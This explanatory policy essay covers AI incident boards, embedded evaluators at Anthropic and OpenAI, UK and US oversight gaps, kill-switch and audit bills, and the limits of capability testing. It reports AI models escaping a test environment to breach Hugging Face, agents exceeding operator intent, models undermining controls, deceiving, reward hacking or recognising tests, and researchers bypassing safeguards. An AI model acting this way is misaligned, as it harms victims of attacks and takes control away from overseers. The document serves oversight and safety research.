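| Compulsory evidence raises the chance of finding the cause to 90 percent | 43 |
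| The review takes six months instead of a year | 36 |
| Trust in the board's independence raises the share that follows its advice to 60 percent | 36 |
| All three changes | 97 |

If attackers gave up the method after one year, the board as described would prevent no break-ins, while a board with all three changes would still prevent 32 of 120. The board's speed therefore matters more when attackers change methods often. The calculation is optimistic in one respect, because it ignores attackers who respond to the report by switching methods.

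Real boards are slow partly by design. Both Greene and the Australian rules would make a board wait until the response to an incident is over, and the average organization reportedly needs eight months to discover a breach and bring it under control, according to Egan and Nie. If the review then takes seven months, the report appears 15 months after the break-in. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete would have grown about ninefold by then, so a description of what the attacker's model could do would be out of date.

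Findings about the victim's defenses would stay useful longer. The NCSC found only old weaknesses behind the agent attacks of autumn 2026, and a 2024 report on any of them would still have been useful. The agency published its assessment within about three months of the rise in attacks, without waiting for a full investigation of each one. Such quick warnings, along with 72-hour reports, can inform defenders while a board is still gathering evidence.

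Compelling companies to provide evidence can slow an investigation, since a company that receives a demand may contest it. Independence can help the board get evidence and get it quickly, because a company that trusts the board may hand over records without being ordered to. Greene suggests moving the board's staff to the White House's cyber office. This would make them independent of CISA, but not of the president, whose administration dismissed the previous members.

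Boards can come closest to anticipating risks by studying incidents that did little harm. The Medicare incident was one, and PM&C valued it mainly for what it revealed about Australia's preparedness. Greene's criteria would let a US board review such near misses if they could have caused widespread damage. But a company can often keep a near miss to itself because no customer notices anything, so a board would seldom hear of one unless companies had a duty to report them.

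Oversight can also begin before an incident. In *Unethical Research* (2016), Federico Pistono and Roman Yampolskiy argued that the lack of an oversight board is a warning sign in AI research, because a group trying to build a malevolent system would be more likely to succeed without one.

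## Outside testers inside AI companies

Unlike incident boards, which start work after something has gone wrong, testers can examine a new model while its maker can still add safeguards or hold it back. AI companies have run such tests for years, mostly with their own staff and sometimes with invited outsiders. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies.

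### How a cyber test leads to safeguards

A test of hacking ability usually starts with isolated tasks. The model gets one flawed program or one capture-the-flag exercise, and a computer checks whether the model succeeded. Testers can run hundreds of these tasks, but a model that does well on them may still be unable to connect the stages of an attack. To test this, they use practice networks, where the model must find its own way from one simulated machine to the next. AISI tested Mythos Preview this way. The most difficult networks also have stronger defenses.

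These tests measure what a model can do alone, whereas the RAND trial measured what a model adds to a beginner's abilities. Testers want a version of the model that seldom refuses, because refusals hide what an attacker who bypassed them could do.

OpenAI has let outsiders evaluate early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. For GPT-5, the outside tests included offensive cybersecurity, deception and the planning of laboratory work. The outside teams used their own methods, and their results supplemented the tests OpenAI runs under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework.

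In such a policy, a company describes dangerous abilities in advance and commits to certain protections if a model has them. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has two levels for cybersecurity. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a complete attack on a reasonably well-protected target. OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. At "Critical", which includes finding and exploiting zero-days in many well-protected systems without human help, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

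Applying such a policy takes judgment because someone has to decide whether numerical test results meet a threshold described in words. Suppose a model solves every isolated task but gets stuck two thirds of the way through a practice network in all ten attempts. One employee might conclude that it can't automate a complete attack, and another that better scaffolding would let it finish. The company decides which conclusion to accept, although it also wants to sell the model.

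Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, released in November, did well on the company's cybersecurity tests. As a safeguard, Anthropic limited it to approved organizations and gave the public Fable 5.2, which is more restricted.

### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The company announced the first arrangement on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The evaluators come from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models and had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports.

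*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues. METR will publish its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices.

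Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, confidential legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may state publicly whether it considers a removal justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information. Readers can therefore learn that METR objected to a removal, even though they can't judge the missing passage themselves.

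Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners in the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's access better than its authority, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change, while METR is at Anthropic by the company's invitation.

The commentator SE Gyges raised this objection in September, before Anthropic announced the terms, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). Gyges argued that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants, and that the two organizations are too close. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

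The October terms address part of this criticism, because a company that wanted a compliant evaluator would be unlikely to give up its veto. But they don't change the number of people or who can end the arrangement.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

On September 12, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would also give embedded evaluators employee-level access. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

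According to TMTPost's *OpenAI引入四家独立机构开展AI安全评估*, the assessors can examine internal models, source code and training data, but each works within an agreed scope. OpenAI's protocols provide for a secure on-site environment, a way to settle disputes, and rules on conflicts of interest. The assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

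*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a four-month project in which six people from Apollo work at OpenAI, investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They want to know whether training rewards such behavior, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits of its access.

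Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter, six-week pilot. Transluce staff will check how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task).

Both pilots address the danger that a model does something harmful its operators never asked for. Neither is designed to measure how much a model would help a beginner attack someone, so a company could get a good report from both teams and still sell a model that makes extortion easier.

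NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it doesn't fulfill the pledge, but welcomes that OpenAI chose credible partners and invited them without being forced to.

### Six companies and a deadline

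The broadest and vaguest arrangement is a voluntary agreement that six companies signed with the White House in late September, which includes independent audits. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, it continued the government's policy of letting AI companies regulate themselves. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an analysis for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) called the agreement a positive step in many ways but found that it left some questions unanswered.

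The White House published the agreement's first deadlines on December 3. By December 31, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are each to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. They have until January 31, 2027, to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

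An auditor normally compares what a company does with a standard. Here the company writes the standard itself, and an auditor who starts work in December may have to wait a month for it.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI | Auditors for six companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the testers | Anthropic | OpenAI | Each company hires its own |
| What they see | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's risk teams do | Internal models, code and training data, within an agreed scope | No common rule announced |
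| Who can redact | Anthropic, in narrow categories | OpenAI, for confidential information | No common rule announced |
| Who can stop a release | Anthropic | OpenAI | The company |

Anthropic and OpenAI both say their evaluators are part of how they keep the White House agreement, so the deadline may change little for them. It could matter more at the other four companies.

More than 100 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organizations proposed stricter conditions in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They argue that an AI company should not own or govern its evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find. They also want each company to have several evaluators with different expertise, who can publicly disagree with one another and with the company's employees.

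OpenAI's four assessors meet the condition about numbers. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators who hold shares in the company or depend on it financially, but no outsider decides whether an evaluator meets them.

### What the British and American institutes can do

AISI can test many of the strongest models because their makers allow it. *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* (Ritchie) explains that AISI has no power to make a company cooperate and could only give advice if it found a serious risk. Because it depends on companies' permission, it has a reason to stay on good terms with them. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow.

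*Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on November 18, 2026, examines this position. It praises AISI's work but warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The committee identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The right-hand column adds an example of each.

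| Gap | What it could mean for cyberattacks |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risks | Each company decides how much hacking ability is too much |
| No legal power to get access to models | A company can keep AISI away from its strongest model |
| No independent verification of safety claims | The public has to believe a company's own test scores |
| Too few controls on internal use, training and containment | A model attacks someone before its release |
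| No safety evidence required before release | A company can release a model it has barely tested |
| No compulsory incident reporting | Other companies don't learn of a danger they share |
| No power to restrict or halt a model | The government can only ask a company to withdraw it |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible releases | Attackers keep an open-weight model forever |
| Inadequate liability and redress | The veterinary wholesaler bears the cost of an attack that an AI company's agent carried out |
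| Weak protection for whistleblowers | An employee who knows of a hidden test result keeps quiet |

The committee wants new laws to close these gaps, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and an international convention. It also acknowledges that most of the strongest models come from American and Chinese companies outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could threaten to keep an unsafe American model off the British market, but British attackers might still use it through a foreign account.

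A legal right to test models would not make the testing safe. In September, Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, told Parliament about incidents over the summer in which agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) lists AISI, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, among the organizations that reported such incidents.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Obernolte and Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill from June, would give CAISI a basis in law. The center would evaluate American and foreign AI systems, write voluntary standards and analyze auditors' reports. Its work on secure development would rely on those reports, public information and information that companies volunteer.

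Other parts of the US government can do much more. In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The government thus took two models off the market without an AI safety law, using a trade power that has no set test for when a model is too dangerous.

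### The July incident and the kill switch bill

In July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had breached its security. The agent was running on OpenAI models, one of them unreleased. OpenAI disclosed that the models had left a test environment during an internal evaluation of their cyber capabilities. It called the incident "unprecedented" and promised stronger protections for future training and tests.

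On July 23, days after the disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the bill would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. It would also let the secretary of homeland security order a slowdown or shutdown in certain emergencies, after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence.

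A company without a working switch could face fines of up to $2 million a day, and one that ignored a shutdown order up to $20 million a day. CISA would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers.

A shutdown order would help against an agent still running on its developer's computers if somebody noticed the agent in time, but it could not undo a break-in that had already happened. Roll Call quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, as saying that no law guarantees companies can shut down a system that slips out of human control.

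### Compulsory audits

A June draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require outside audits twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, although Trahan is a Democrat.

On July 23, the same day as the kill switch bill, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The audits would apply to large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

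OpenAI supports the measure, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A company that already has outside assessors may gain if its competitors have to pay for them too. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September.

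Under the June draft, a licensed auditor, called an "independent verification organization", would check whether the developer follows the law and whether its safety policy achieves an acceptable level of protection. Protection is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits but could cause an attack that does $500 billion in damage. An auditor who puts the chance of the attack at 1 percent would calculate an expected loss of $5 billion and approve, while one who puts it at 5 percent would calculate $25 billion and object. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented attack that precisely, so the verdict could depend on which auditor the company has.

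The draft's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out much of the danger from unskilled attackers. It covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It includes help that a model gives a person with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it includes cyberattacks only if a model carries them out with "no meaningful human oversight or intervention". If a model guided a beginner step by step through an attack on several hospitals, the attack would not count, even if more than 50 patients died. The definition fits the July incident better than the case of the extortionist who directed Claude against 17 organizations.

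The audits would also not cover smaller models. The draft applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations by companies with more than $50 million in yearly revenue. As training becomes more efficient, a model below the computing limit may be able to do what only a larger one could do before.

### Abilities that tests miss

A model can fail every test and still succeed for an attacker who tries more often. If it has probability p of completing an attack in one attempt, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

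1 − (1 − p)^n

The table compares a test of ten attempts, the number AISI used on its practice networks, with an attacker who makes 500.

| True success rate per attempt | Chance that 10 attempts reveal it | Chance that 500 attempts succeed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 65 percent | Almost 100 percent |
| 1 percent | 10 percent | 99 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 1 percent | 39 percent |

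A model that fails ten times in a row may still have a true success rate as high as 26 percent. An attacker who makes 500 attempts on one company will probably alert it, but one who searches a downloaded program for flaws can fail repeatedly without anyone noticing. Testers can learn more from a few attempts by measuring how many steps the model completes, since a model that nearly succeeds in ten attempts is more worrying than one that never gets started.

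Testers also need time to learn how to get the best performance from a model. In 2025, METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and expected that more effort would show higher performance, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR concluded that testing a model's abilities before release is not enough by itself to manage the risk.

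Even a thorough test just before release can come too late. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of the finished version could have caught a problem that arose much earlier. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and an outsider who receives only the model can't check those procedures. Apollo's third concern is that models may recognize a test, which would make their behavior in it a poor guide to their behavior elsewhere.

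These are good reasons to have testers inside the company, though Apollo benefits when companies accept them. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If a second team can repeat a test, readers don't have to rely on one evaluator's relationship with the company.

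### Open-weight models and the passage of time

Testing an open-weight model can prevent misuse only if it happens before release. Afterwards, the maker can't install a better filter, and a kill switch would stop only the copies on the maker's own computers. Attackers can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, so testers should do the same before release and judge the model by how it then behaves. The House of Commons committee is particularly concerned about Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap and easy to adopt, but the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI won't examine those models.

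Closed models also change after a test, because their makers adjust the safeguards and users build better scaffolding. The Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards within weeks of its release. A company therefore has to keep testing a model for as long as people use it.

Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are developing faster than the methods for evaluating them. In May, AISI reported that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every five months. At that rate, it would grow by about 74 percent during Apollo's four-month pilot (2^(4/5) ≈ 1.74).

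An old test result can still serve as a warning. In AISI's tests, open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones. If a closed model passes a dangerous threshold in January, defenders should expect attackers to be able to download a similarly capable model between May and August. Defenders can use that time to patch their systems, but only if the company or its evaluators publish the result promptly.
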